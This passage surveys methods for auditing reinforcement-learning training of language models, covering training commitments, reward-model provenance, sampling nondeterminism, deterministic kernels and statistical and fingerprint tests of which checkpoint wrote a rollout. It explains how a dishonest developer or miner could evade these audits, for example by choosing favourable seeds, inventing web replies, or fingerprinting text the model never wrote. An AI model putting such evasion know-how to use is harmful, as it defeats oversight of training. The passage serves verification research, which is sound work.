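The most explicit published list of what such a record needs comes from Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, the June 2026 blueprint for zero-knowledge proofs of large training runs. Its basic protocol covers pretraining. Before the run, the trainer publishes

$$h_{\text{commit}} = H\big(H(\text{spec}) \,\|\, R(\text{dataset}) \,\|\, R(W_0)\big)$$

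Here $H$ is a hash, $R$ a Merkle root and $W_0$ the initial weights. The specification, spec, describes one complete training step, including the architecture, optimizer, numerical precision, data order and random seeds. It stays private, and the auditor sees only its hash. During the run, the trainer publishes Merkle roots of intermediate results at every step. The auditor later picks some of these results at random, and the trainer must prove that the specified computation produced them.

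Reinforcement learning breaks this scheme because the rollouts can't be part of the dataset root. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose five additions:

- **Seed commitment.** The specification includes the random seed and sampler settings for every rollout.
- **Rollout verification.** The trainer proves that the committed policy, run with the committed seed, gives exactly the stored text.
- **Reference-model binding.** The specification points to a commitment to the frozen reference policy. This is typically the checkpoint from the end of earlier training, which has its own proof.
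- **Reward commitment.** If a program computes the reward, the program goes into the specification. If a trained model does, that model's training run gets its own $h_{\text{commit}}$, and the policy's specification refers to it.
- **Clipping checks.** For each sampled token, the trainer proves whether the clipping condition applied.

The list omits the critic, although the extension is supposed to cover PPO. It also omits tool replies and discarded rollouts. The seed commitment is weaker than deriving seeds from the verifier's random number at each step, because a trainer who fixes all the seeds in advance can try the run with several sets and commit to the one they prefer.

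Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with rule-based rewards for mathematics and code. The trainer then has no reward model to account for, and checking a reward means rerunning a deterministic program. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes typical rules of this kind. For some mathematics problems, the model must put its final answer in a box, where a program can find it, and its programming solutions are run against test cases. The report describes using such rules where possible because they are hard to manipulate.

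The record must commit to the exact reward program, even if the program is simple. A program that looks for a boxed number will give 0 to a correct answer that ends with "The answer is 77". Lambert notes that some developers reward code only if it passes every test, while others give partial credit. If the tests have a time limit, a solution may pass on a fast machine and fail on a slow one, so the record should include the limit and the measured running time to let a verifier set aside borderline cases.

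The reinforcement-learning extension is one of thirteen open problems in the blueprint, and nobody has built it. It depends on another of the thirteen, a zero-knowledge proof of the gradient computation for a full language model in the number formats that chips use. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, nobody has yet produced such a proof. They call this the riskiest milestone in their plan, and failure would force them to redesign the protocol.

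### Reward models have training runs of their own

Many tasks have no rule that a program could apply to score a response. DeepSeek-V3's developers used a reward model to score creative writing and to judge whether freely worded responses matched a known answer. When the reward is learned, the record must also include the reward model's training run, and often several others.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a concrete case. For general requests, its developers used one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. They trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers, which they generated by prompting DeepSeek-V3, and the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. A verifier who wanted to trace a helpfulness score back to its origins would have to check that

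1. the committed helpfulness model gave this score to this rollout,
2. training on the 66,000 pairs produced that model,
3. DeepSeek-V3 produced the data in those pairs,
4. DeepSeek-V3 came from its declared training, which itself included reinforcement learning, and
5. the reward model used in *that* training, which started from a supervised checkpoint of DeepSeek-V3, came from its own declared preference data.

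The reward model's own training is easy to verify. The helpfulness model took only about 260 steps, with one pass through the data in batches of 256, so a verifier could replay all of them. Most of the work is in verifying DeepSeek-V3's training history.

How far back the verifier needs to check depends on the claim. To certify that the declared rewards drove the declared updates, the verifier only needs to check the scores against the committed reward model. But this doesn't reveal what the reward model favours. A developer could train one to prefer answers with some hidden property, and every score would still pass the check. To support a claim that the policy learned from judgements about helpfulness, the prover must also open the reward model's training to verification.

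Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *VRMaaS*, built a system for the first of these checks, which produces a zero-knowledge proof that a committed reward model gave a particular score. Hashes of the prompt and the response tie each proof to one request. Without this link, a proof that the model once gave some text a high score could be attached to the wrong rollout. In their comparison, an ordinary inference proof stayed valid after six kinds of such substitution, while their system rejected all six.

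In tests on reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and inputs of up to 1,024 tokens, a proof of one score took between 50 and 206 seconds to produce and 2 to 5 seconds to verify. For a step with 512 rollouts, proving every score one after another would take between 7 and 29 hours, so a prover would have to prove only a sample of the scores or use many machines.

The proof doesn't cover the conversion of text into tokens, so someone has to check that separately. It covers a version of the reward model with simplified arithmetic, which agreed with the original on 93.5% to 99% of comparisons between two answers. The trainer would have to use this version's scores in the run, or the proof would concern slightly different rewards from those used in training. Liao and colleagues state that they don't prove that the reward model is well trained or unbiased.

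### Human labels and live websites

A verifier can recompute a reward if it has the program that computes it, and an advantage if it has the rewards, but it can't recompute a person's opinion. If the record contains the label "answer A is better", a matching hash shows that nobody has changed the label since the prover committed to it, but not that a person gave it. The prover might have asked a language model, or picked the label that pushed the policy in the direction the prover wanted.

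As further evidence, the people who label the answers could sign their labels with personal keys, and a labelling company could supply payment records. But a signature proves only that someone used the key, and a paid worker can paste in a model's verdict. The verifier could also have its own staff relabel a sample. Strong disagreement would be suspicious, but agreement would be only weak evidence that people made the original labels, because a good model's labels would often agree with people's too.

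Replies from the outside world raise the same difficulty. Suppose the policy searches the web during a rollout, and the prover stores the page that came back. In a replay, the verifier can feed the stored page to the policy and check that the policy's later tokens fit it, but cannot confirm that the website sent that page. The site may have changed since then, and the encryption websites normally use leaves no signature that an outsider could check afterwards. A prover could therefore invent a page that leads the policy to the behaviour the prover wants to reward.

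The prover can avoid this problem by giving the policy a frozen copy of the websites and committing to the copy before the run. The verifier can then repeat every search, but the training is less realistic because the policy never practises on live pages. If the training needs live access, the verifier could route the traffic through a recorder it controls, so that it doesn't have to trust the prover's account of the replies. Programs in a sandbox are easier to repeat, provided the record fixes everything that can vary, such as the software versions, the clock and any random numbers.

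| The verifier can recompute | Someone has to attest |
|---|---|
| Rewards from a committed program or model | Human preferences and safety labels |
| Replies from a committed sandbox or frozen website copy | Replies from live websites and outside services |
| Advantages, clipping and the update | Who wrote the prompts and the answer key |

### A complete record for one GRPO step

Consider a run on mathematics problems, without tools, in which each step uses 64 prompts and 8 rollouts per prompt, or 512 rollouts. The size of the record follows from a few assumptions:

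- A prompt has 200 tokens on average and an answer has 4,000, which makes about 2.05 million answer tokens.
- A token number or a probability takes 4 bytes, and a hash or seed takes 32.
- The trainer makes two updates from the rollouts, with 256 rollouts in each, and uses a reference policy.
- The sampler stores a fingerprint of the model's internal state for each token, as evidence of which model processed the text. Grail's fingerprints take 4 bytes per token, while those in INTELLECT-2 take about 8. This record uses 4.

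| Field | Size | Can the verifier recompute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the previous record, weights, optimizer state, reference policy, code and settings | Under 1 KB | Yes, from the opened files |
| Prompts | 51 KB | Yes, from the committed list and the verifier's random number |
| Rollout seeds | 16 KB | Yes, from the same random number |
| Answer tokens | 8.2 MB | Only if sampling is exactly repeatable |
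| Source of each token, and whether the trainer clipped it | 2.0 MB | Yes, except for borderline clipping |
| Token probabilities reported by the sampler | 8.2 MB | Approximately |
| Token probabilities computed by the trainer | 8.2 MB | Approximately |
| Token probabilities under the reference policy | 8.2 MB | Approximately |
| Fingerprints of internal states | 8.2 MB | Approximately |
| Rewards | 2 KB | Yes, by running the reward program |
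| Advantages | 2 KB | Yes, from the rewards |
| Hashes of the weights and optimizer state after each update | 128 bytes | By replay, if the arithmetic is exactly repeatable; otherwise the verifier compares the weights themselves |

The total is about 43 MB. The record lists token probabilities from both the sampler and the trainer because the two use different software and get slightly different values for the same weights. In INTELLECT-2, the sampler's values were too unstable to train on, so the trainer computed its own.

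To check a group of eight answers to one prompt, a verifier would run the reward program on each answer and calculate the advantages. If two answers are correct, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The advantages should then be +1.73 for the correct answers and −0.58 for the others. To open a single rollout, the prover sends about 84 KB of data and nine hashes that link it to the Merkle root.

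This record takes up far less space than the model. INTELLECT-2's weights took up 62 GB, more than the records of 1,000 such steps combined. Lambert reports that hard reasoning problems can take 10,000 to over 100,000 tokens per answer. With an average of 40,000, the record of a step would grow to about 430 MB, still under 1% of the size of the weights. So a developer has little reason to discard rollouts to save space. Keeping the weights from every step takes much more space, 62 TB for 1,000 steps without the optimizer state. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider a similar amount, 81 TB, modest for a frontier developer.

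The answer tokens are the weak point in the record. The verifier can work out which weights, prompt, seed and settings should have produced each answer, but resampling with them may produce different text even if the prover was honest.

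## Why a sampled rollout is hard to reproduce exactly

A language model's answers are hard to reproduce exactly because the probabilities it samples tokens from can differ slightly between two runs on the same text, even when the computer repeats the same random numbers. Most of these differences have no effect, but occasionally one changes a token, and the rest of the answer changes with it.

### Drawing a token with a seed

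At each position in an answer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a *logit*. A higher logit means a more probable token. According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a method for checking companies that run language models for others, most current software then uses the *Gumbel-max trick*. The sampler draws a random number $g_i$ for each token and picks the token with the largest total:

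$$t = \arg\max_i \,(\ell_i + T g_i)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, so the sampler picks each token with exactly its probability at temperature $T$. At temperature 0, the sampler ignores the random numbers and always picks the token with the highest logit.

To reproduce a rollout's random numbers, a verifier needs the same seed and the same generator, which is the formula that computes the numbers from the seed. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), which describes a language model whose training anyone can replay step by step, notes that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA chip and an Apple chip produce three different sequences from one seed. Even on a single chip, the numbers can depend on how the software divides the work. The developers therefore use a generator that computes the number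 at position $i$ directly from the seed and $i$. With a generator like this, a verifier could check the 3,000th token of a rollout without drawing the random numbers for the tokens before it.

Once both sides have the same random numbers, only the logits can change the choice.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most numbers in a model with a fixed number of significant digits and round after each operation. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it first gets 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 is 1238, which rounds to 1240.

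Real chips keep more digits, but every logit comes from a very long chain of such sums. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that even a sum of eight numbers can give 102 different totals when their order is shuffled.

### A near tie between two tokens

Suppose the model can begin its answer to the prime-number question with either "First" or "List", and gives them probabilities of 0.600 and 0.400. The temperature is 1, and the seed produces the random numbers 0.210 for "First" and 0.614 for "List". The sampler adds each random number to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the larger sum. Using logits instead of log probabilities would pick the same token. A verifier then re-runs the model with the same seed, but on a different number of chips, and gets probabilities of 0.599 and 0.401.

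| Token | Random number | Original probability | Original total | Re-run probability | Re-run total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.210 | 0.600 | **−0.301** | 0.599 | −0.302 |
| List | 0.614 | 0.400 | −0.302 | 0.401 | **−0.300** |

The original answer begins with "First" and the re-run begins with "List". Each later token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the two answers may be very different. One might explain what a prime number is and reach 77, while the other might list the primes, include 1 by mistake and reach 78.

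Any one token is unlikely to flip. With two candidates, the share of seeds that flip the choice equals the change in probability, which here is one in 1,000. But rollouts are long, and if every token had a one-in-1,000 chance of flipping, a 4,000-token answer would come out the same less than 2% of the time.

Thinking Machines observed this in an experiment at temperature 0, where the seed has no effect. They asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 and included Feynman's birth date, May 11, 1918. The answers first differed at the next token, where 992 began to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

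### Why noise matters less in a gradient step

Replaying a gradient step introduces the same kind of rounding errors, but the step uses recorded text instead of sampling new text. The errors shift the new weights only slightly, so a verifier can allow for them with a distance threshold, as in Jia and colleagues' ResNet-20 experiment.

No similar threshold works for resampled text, because once a token has flipped, an honest rollout may differ from the re-run as much as one the prover invented. A flipped token can also change the update. If the fourth answer in the prime-number example comes out wrong in the re-run, the advantages change from +1, −1, −1, +1 to +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, which gives a very different gradient. A verifier should therefore replay the update with the recorded answers and check separately where those answers came from.

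### Batch size, chips and experts

Thinking Machines argue that the noise in text generation mostly doesn't come from the many cores of a graphics chip (GPU) finishing their work in an unpredictable order. When they repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, they got exactly the same bits every time.

The main cause is that generation software processes many requests together in a batch, whose size changes as requests arrive and finish. With a large batch, each core can compute a whole sum. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the parts, which changes the order of addition. The software may also switch to a different *kernel*, a small program that carries out one operation on the GPU. An answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was.

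*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. The researchers ran 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature 0 under three levels of load. The wording changed on 790 problems for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 484 for Llama-3.1-70B. The final answer changed on only 33 and 16 problems, respectively, but in reinforcement learning each such change could alter a reward.

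Large models run on several GPUs at once, and the number of GPUs can also change the output. Two GPUs may each add up half the terms of a sum before combining the results, while eight would each add up an eighth. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) shows that kernels designed to give the same result at any batch size don't solve this problem. Varying only the number of GPUs changed the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on a mathematics competition by more than 4%.

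Results also vary between kinds of chip. Some round once when they multiply two numbers and add a third, while others round after each operation. Apple GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, but NVIDIA GPUs normally keep them. Donaghy and colleagues therefore distinguish *determinism*, which means getting the same result again on the same machine, from *reproducibility*, which means getting it on different hardware. The "deterministic mode" of most machine-learning software offers only determinism.

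Noise has a larger effect in *mixture-of-experts* models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can send the token to a different one. This happens before the sampler chooses a token, and it can also happen when a verifier replays a gradient step. In some designs each expert has limited capacity, so a token's route also depends on the other requests in the batch. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose committing to the routing choices at every step, along with a fixed rule for breaking ties.

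Reducing the noise without eliminating it may not help much. In *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026) ran a mixture-of-experts model twice, changing only one number at the start of one run by the smallest possible amount. On later tokens, the difference between the two runs' probabilities was 69–91% as large as the difference between those computed by ordinary generation software and ordinary training software.

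### Separate software for generation and training

Generation produces one token at a time for a changing set of requests, while training processes whole texts at once. Developers therefore tend to use different programs for the two jobs, with different kernels and different ways of dividing the model among GPUs. In a run by Zhu and colleagues that used vLLM for generation and Megatron for training, the two programs assigned different probabilities to 88.2% of tokens.

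Developers have their own reason to want exact reproducibility. When one program generates samples and another trains on them, small differences in the probabilities they compute make even samples from the current weights slightly off-policy. In the run with unmodified software, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, peaked at 34.3% and fell to 2.2% by step 300. A run in which the two programs' probabilities were identical reached 36.7%.

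The benefit isn't always visible. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) found no meaningful improvement in reward over 50 steps. Zhu and colleagues also avoided the collapse by combining several statistical corrections, although these added 35–47% to the time per step and left some of the mismatch. Still, some developers already want the exact arithmetic that a regulator might ask for.

### Tools that answer differently each time

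Exact arithmetic isn't enough to reproduce a rollout if the policy receives different inputs. A search engine may return a new page, or two tools may reply in the opposite order, and the policy then continues from a different text.

Coding agents make exact reproduction harder because nobody knows in advance how many separate sequences of text a task will produce. LMSYS (2026) describes Miles, a training system that records the whole tree of sequences and is being adapted to agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

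A verifier who feeds stored replies back to the policy also needs to know when each one arrived, since a reply that arrives one token later may lead to a different answer.

### Making the arithmetic repeatable

One way to make a rollout reproducible is to record the contents of every batch. Thinking Machines notes that generation software produces identical output when it gets the same requests in the same batches. But a verifier checking one rollout would also have to regenerate the others that shared its batches. If 512 rollouts ran together, checking one could take nearly as much computation as checking all of them.

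Another way is to record the rounding. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh's 2024 log, described earlier, does this for gradient steps on fixed data. Most later work on generation instead changes the kernels, which makes a log unnecessary.

Thinking Machines' kernels add the terms of each sum in the same order whatever the batch size. For attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens, they split long sums into pieces of a fixed size, whereas ordinary software varies the size to keep all the cores busy. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The kernels were slower, however. Generating 1,000 short answers with Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the kernels and 42 seconds with an improved one.

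SGLang and vLLM have since added deterministic modes based on the same idea. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), ordinary SGLang produced up to 18 different outputs in a test of 50 trials, while the deterministic mode always produced one. Xin and colleagues later found that seeded rollouts in SGLang's deterministic mode still changed if another request in the batch used certain different sampling settings, although they stayed the same when every request used ordinary temperature sampling. The deterministic modes also took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings.

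*Detent* removes most of this slowdown. It reports that many fast kernels already give the same result for any batch size, and that results vary because the software switches between kernels. Before generation starts, the system sets the few values that determine the choice of kernel to suit the expected workload, then keeps them fixed. In tests on three models with up to 70 billion parameters, all 512 seeded rollouts for each model were bit-for-bit identical when run in different batches. Generation ran at 84–92% of normal speed.

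The prover should commit to these fixed values before the run, along with the sampler settings, because different values can produce different text from the same seed.

Matching the generator to the trainer is harder because the two divide their work differently. An early attempt, vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* (2025), used the same kernels in both programs for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which made the run 2.4 times slower. *IsoExec* has each program check that it is following a shared specification of every choice that affects rounding. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) uses a separate generator that also matches its trainer exactly, but Zhu and colleagues found that steps took 7 to 11 times as long with it because it couldn't divide the model among GPUs in the usual ways.

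Zhu and colleagues avoid the need for a common order. Where possible, they have each GPU calculate complete sums, so the results only need to be concatenated. Elsewhere, they convert the partial results to integers on a common scale before adding them. Integer addition needs no rounding, so any order gives the same total. In a 300-step run, the generator and the trainer agreed exactly on all 16.6 billion tokens, although they split the model differently across GPUs. The trainer's peak memory use rose by 21–34%, but the time per step hardly changed.

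| System | What stays identical | Time compared with ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Answers from one GPU at any batch size | 1.6 to 2.1 times, for generation |
| vLLM and TorchTitan | Probabilities in generation and training | "2.4x slower", for the RL run |
| Deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, measured by Xin and colleagues | Answers at any batch size, with the exception above for SGLang | 1.67 to 10.3 times, per generated token |
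| *IsoExec* (Jiang) | Probabilities in generation and training | 1.25 times, per training step |
| *Detent* (Xin and colleagues) | Answers at any batch size | 1.04 to 1.17 times, per generated token |
| Zhu and colleagues | Probabilities in generation and training, with the model divided differently | 0.98 to 1.04 times, per training step |

The figures come from different models and measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the systems precisely. But they show that exact generation no longer has to double the cost of a run. Large developers have also adopted the approach. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes kernels that produce bit-for-bit identical results in pre-training, post-training and generation, with "minimal performance overhead".

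### Deterministic training and its limits

Replaying the update exactly, rather than within a tolerance, also requires a deterministic backward pass. The guarantee from Zhu and colleagues covers only the probabilities, and their attention gradients still depend on how the trainer divides long texts among GPUs.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that deterministic training adds 1.6–8.2% to the total time for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight GPUs. Most of this comes from the backward pass of attention, which takes 23–82% longer in deterministic mode but is only part of each training step. The attention overhead grows with the length of the text, so determinism could add a larger percentage to the training time for reinforcement learning on very long answers.

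Exact reproduction is harder still when individual layers are divided among GPUs. The deterministic settings available for combining the GPUs' results reduce communication speed by 64–89%, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose writing a special kernel to avoid this slowdown.

Nearly all of these systems also require the verifier to have the same kind of hardware as the prover. Detent's outputs match only within one deployment, with the same software version, type of GPU and number of GPUs. OPEN-1B avoids this requirement by fixing the order of every sum and the treatment of very small numbers, so an auditor can replay a training step on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple GPU or an ordinary processor and get the same bits. This gives up some speed because each chip must follow the common order instead of its fastest one. OPEN-1B applies the method to pretraining a 1.6-billion-parameter model on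 fixed data, not to reinforcement learning.

### Checking the recorded tokens instead

A verifier can also avoid resampling by running the committed checkpoint over the whole text, including the recorded answer, in one forward pass. This produces the logits at every position. Karvonen and colleagues note that it often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generating them one by one.

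Checking a recorded rollout instead of regenerating it also stops errors from spreading. The verifier calculates each token's probabilities from the recorded tokens before it, so if a small numerical difference changes which of two nearly tied tokens is picked, only that position is affected. If the verifier has the seed, it can reuse the same random numbers to see which token it would have picked. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and where they didn't, there were usually only two or three plausible candidates.

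With exact arithmetic, this check is equivalent to a full replay. If the seed selects each recorded token given the tokens before it, generating from the prompt must produce the same answer. This equivalence requires the single pass to give exactly the same logits as token-by-token generation, which ordinary software doesn't guarantee. In the *Detent* tests, all 512 rollouts for each model also passed this comparison.

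An exact replay proves that the recorded answer is the only one that the committed weights, prompt, settings and seed could have produced, given any recorded tool replies. If the seed comes from the verifier's random number, the prover cannot choose which answer to record. A prover who generated a hundred answers for position 17 with different seeds and logged its favourite would fail the check unless the assigned seed produced the same answer.

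A check with a tolerance gives the prover some choice over which tokens it logs. If 1% of the tokens in a 4,000-token answer are close enough that another token would also pass, the prover has about 40 places where it could switch tokens and continue from there. It could explore many of these branches and log the one that best suited its purpose.

Without a seed, the check shows only that the recorded values are consistent with the committed model having processed the text, not that the model wrote it. Karvonen and colleagues call this a proof of *reconstructability*, as opposed to *generation authenticity*. The prover could have a person write the answer, run the model over it, and record the true probabilities and internal fingerprints. Any further evidence that the model wrote the text has to come from how probable the words are under the model.

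## Testing whether the model in training wrote the data

A verifier may need to test two kinds of claim about who wrote the training data. In a declared reinforcement-learning run, the prover says that a particular checkpoint sampled the rollouts, and the verifier wants to confirm it. In a run that the prover calls ordinary fine-tuning, the prover says that people or an older model wrote the dataset, and the verifier wants to know whether the model in training wrote it instead. Both checks can start from the probabilities that the model gives to the text. But a prover that hides rollouts has many more ways to mislead the verifier, because it can alter the text and withhold the seeds and settings that produced it.

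### Comparing surprise with expected surprise

The *surprisal* of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, measured in *nats* if the logarithm is natural. In the earlier example of a near tie, the model gave "First" a probability of 0.6 and "List" 0.4, so "First" has a surprisal of 0.51 nats and "List" 0.92. The average surprisal of tokens sampled from these probabilities is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.4 × 0.92 = 0.67 nats, which is the *entropy* of the distribution. The surprisal of "First" is therefore 0.16 nats below average, and that of "List" is 0.24 nats above.

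Over a long text that the model really sampled, these differences mostly cancel out. The verifier adds them up and divides by the standard deviation of the sum:

$$z = \frac{\sum_{n=1}^{N} (s_n - H_n)}{\sqrt{\sum_{n=1}^{N} V_n}}$$

Here $s_n$ is the surprisal of token $n$, $H_n$ is the entropy of the model's distribution at that position, and $V_n$ is the variance of the surprisal under the same distribution. One forward pass over the text gives all three. If the model sampled the text, $z$ should lie between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time.

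Suppose a rollout has 1,000 tokens that are on average 0.1 nats more surprising than expected, with a standard deviation of 1 nat per token. The total excess is 100 nats and the standard deviation of the total is $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$ nats, so $z$ is about 3.2. An honest sample would score this high less than once in 1,000 tries. With 100 tokens, the same average excess per token would give a $z$ of 1, which is common for an honest sample.

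The tokens of a text depend on one another, but each difference still has an expected value of zero given the tokens before it. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) uses this property to prove that the error rates of a similar test fall exponentially with the length of the text. The guarantee is very loose for short texts. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a tolerance of 0.1 nats, guaranteeing that the test misses at most 1% of the model's own texts takes several million tokens. A large training run has that many, but for a single rollout the verifier has to rely on the normal approximation and experiments. In the paper's experiments with 300-token texts, the test recognised between 72% and 100% of a model's own output while wrongly attributing at most 1% of human texts to the model.

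A $z$ near zero doesn't prove that the model sampled the text, because other sources can produce the same average. Karvonen and colleagues showed this with a *quantized* model, which stores its weights in fewer bits and gives slightly different probabilities. They adjusted its temperature until its output had the same average surprisal as the original model's. A detector that used average surprisal then did little better than guessing.

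### Telling neighbouring checkpoints apart

Confirming a declared rollout also means confirming which checkpoint wrote it. If the verifier has both candidates, say checkpoints 39 and 40, the most powerful test is to compare the probabilities they give to the text:

$$\Lambda = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \frac{p_{40}(y_n)}{p_{39}(y_n)}$$

If checkpoint 40 wrote the text, this log-likelihood ratio has an expected value equal to the number of tokens times the average *Kullback–Leibler divergence* per token, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. Suppose one training step produces a divergence of 0.0001 nats per token. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) estimates the entropy of its test texts at about 0.71 bits per byte, or roughly 2 nats per token if a token has four bytes. The divergence would then be about 1/20,000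 of the text's entropy.

At that divergence, 100,000 tokens give an expected log-likelihood ratio of 10, which makes the text about 22,000 times as probable under checkpoint 40 as under checkpoint 39. The log ratio has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2 \times 10} \approx 4.5$ across samples, so a verifier who chose the checkpoint with the higher likelihood would be wrong about 1% of the time.

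For a single answer of 4,000 tokens, however, the expected ratio is only 0.4 and its standard deviation is 0.9, so the verifier would choose wrongly about a third of the time. A better statistic wouldn't solve this, because a lower bound from Radvand and colleagues implies that the two error rates of any test at this length must add up to at least 34%.

Checkpoints further apart in training are much easier to distinguish. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the distance between two models. If the policy moved steadily in one direction, ten steps would produce a divergence of 0.01 nats per token, and 1,000 tokens would be enough for an expected ratio of 10. In real training the policy changes direction, so the divergence would probably grow more slowly.

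The actual divergence depends on the run, but single steps of reinforcement learning are small. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and compared the weights before and after each step, in the 16-bit format that the models compute with. About 99% of the weights were unchanged. The remaining 1% of a 7-billion-parameter model is 70 million weights, so the 99% figure doesn't measure how much the output changed. But it suggests that a test that can distinguish two different models may not be able to distinguish a model from its own version one step earlier.

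Numerical noise also makes the test harder. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* compares the log-probabilities that generation and training software compute from the same weights. The average difference was small, but on a few tokens it came close to 1 nat, or 10,000 times the average signal in the example above.

Li, Zhou and Lan (*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) suggest a way to separate numerical noise from the effect of outdated weights. They compute a third probability for each token, using the training software with the weights the sampler used. The gap between this probability and the sampler's is numerical noise, which stayed roughly constant in their runs. Training since the sampler last received new weights makes the current model's probability differ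 from the third one, and this difference grew with the number of updates.

A verifier could use the declared checkpoint to recompute the probabilities that the sampler reported. If the discrepancy between the reported and recomputed values kept growing from step to step, the prover might be sampling from older weights than it declared. This would catch a careless prover, but a dishonest one could run the declared checkpoint over the finished text and report the resulting probabilities instead.

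When a verifier is enforcing a cap on reinforcement learning, confusing checkpoint 39 with checkpoint 40 does little harm, because answers from both are the model's own output. The confusion matters more when the verifier is certifying that a run was strictly on-policy. It can then pool all the rollouts from a step, which may contain millions of tokens, but pooling won't reveal a few outdated answers among hundreds of current ones.

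### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

A model's internal values carry much more information about it than the tokens it chooses. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses these values to make a fingerprint that lets customers check which model an outside provider runs for them. At every 32nd token, the provider takes the model's last internal state, a list of several thousand numbers, and keeps the 128 largest in magnitude, along with their positions, because rounding errors affect large values less than small ones. The provider then encodes the 128 values as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes. Storing the full internal states for the same 32 tokens would take 262 kilobytes.

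The verifier runs the declared model over the finished text and compares the values it computes with those in the fingerprint. Computers store such numbers in a binary form of scientific notation, with an exponent for the rough size and a *mantissa* for the digits. The verifier rejects the fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much where the exponents agree.

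| Difference between provider and verifier | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Only the type or number of GPUs, or the attention software | At most 28 |
| An undisclosed instruction added to the prompt | At least 67 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

The method made no errors in these tests, even when the added instruction was only a short request to praise tacos. But the gap between honest and dishonest cases would shrink if the models were nearly identical. Ong and colleagues warn that slight gradient updates to a model are "significantly harder" to detect, and neighbouring checkpoints in reinforcement learning differ by such an update.

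INTELLECT-2 used these fingerprints to check rollouts from outside contributors. Jaghouar and colleagues report that producing them slowed generation by about 1%, and that validators could check a rollout up to 100 times faster than a contributor could generate it.

Templar Research's grail network uses a smaller fingerprint. It takes the 32 largest internal values at a position and sorts each into one of 16 size classes, keeping its sign. The classes are narrow for small values and wide for large ones, so rounding errors rarely move a value far. The network then multiplies the signed class numbers by random whole numbers known to both sides and adds them up to get a 4-byte number. The validator checks 16 positions and accepts a small difference at each.

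Templar Research calculates that a miner who guessed would have at most a 0.16% chance of passing at one position, and about one chance in $2^{148}$ of passing at all 16. The calculation assumes that every possible sum is equally likely. Sums of many random terms cluster around zero, so a miner who guessed values near zero would do better, but would still have almost no chance of passing at all 16 positions.

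In early use, Templar Research found that some miners submitted valid fingerprints for text that the correct model had not sampled. A valid fingerprint shows only that a model processed a text, not that it wrote it. Ong and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation.

### Checking how the tokens were chosen

Both projects therefore added checks on token probabilities. Jaghouar and colleagues expect most tokens in an honest rollout to have a probability near 1, with fewer and fewer at lower values. If a smaller model wrote the text, a second cluster appears near 0, consisting of tokens the declared model would hardly ever choose. They also require each answer to reach the maximum length or finish with an end marker whose probability under the model was above 0.1. This stops contributors from cutting answers short to save computation, but it also rejects honest answers that end at an unlikely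 point.

Templar Research tried several statistics and settled on the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, adding the median in harder cases. The validator computes these over the whole rollout to detect a different model, and over the opening tokens to detect tampering at the start. Honest rollouts sometimes fail this test, so the network penalises a miner only when a significant fraction of its sampled rollouts fail. But it bans a miner immediately, for about two hours, for a failed fingerprint.

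A low 10th percentile can also come from a prompt that allows many different answers. The $z$ statistic handles this better because it compares each token with the model's uncertainty at that position. It needs the whole probability distribution, which the validator already computes in its forward pass.

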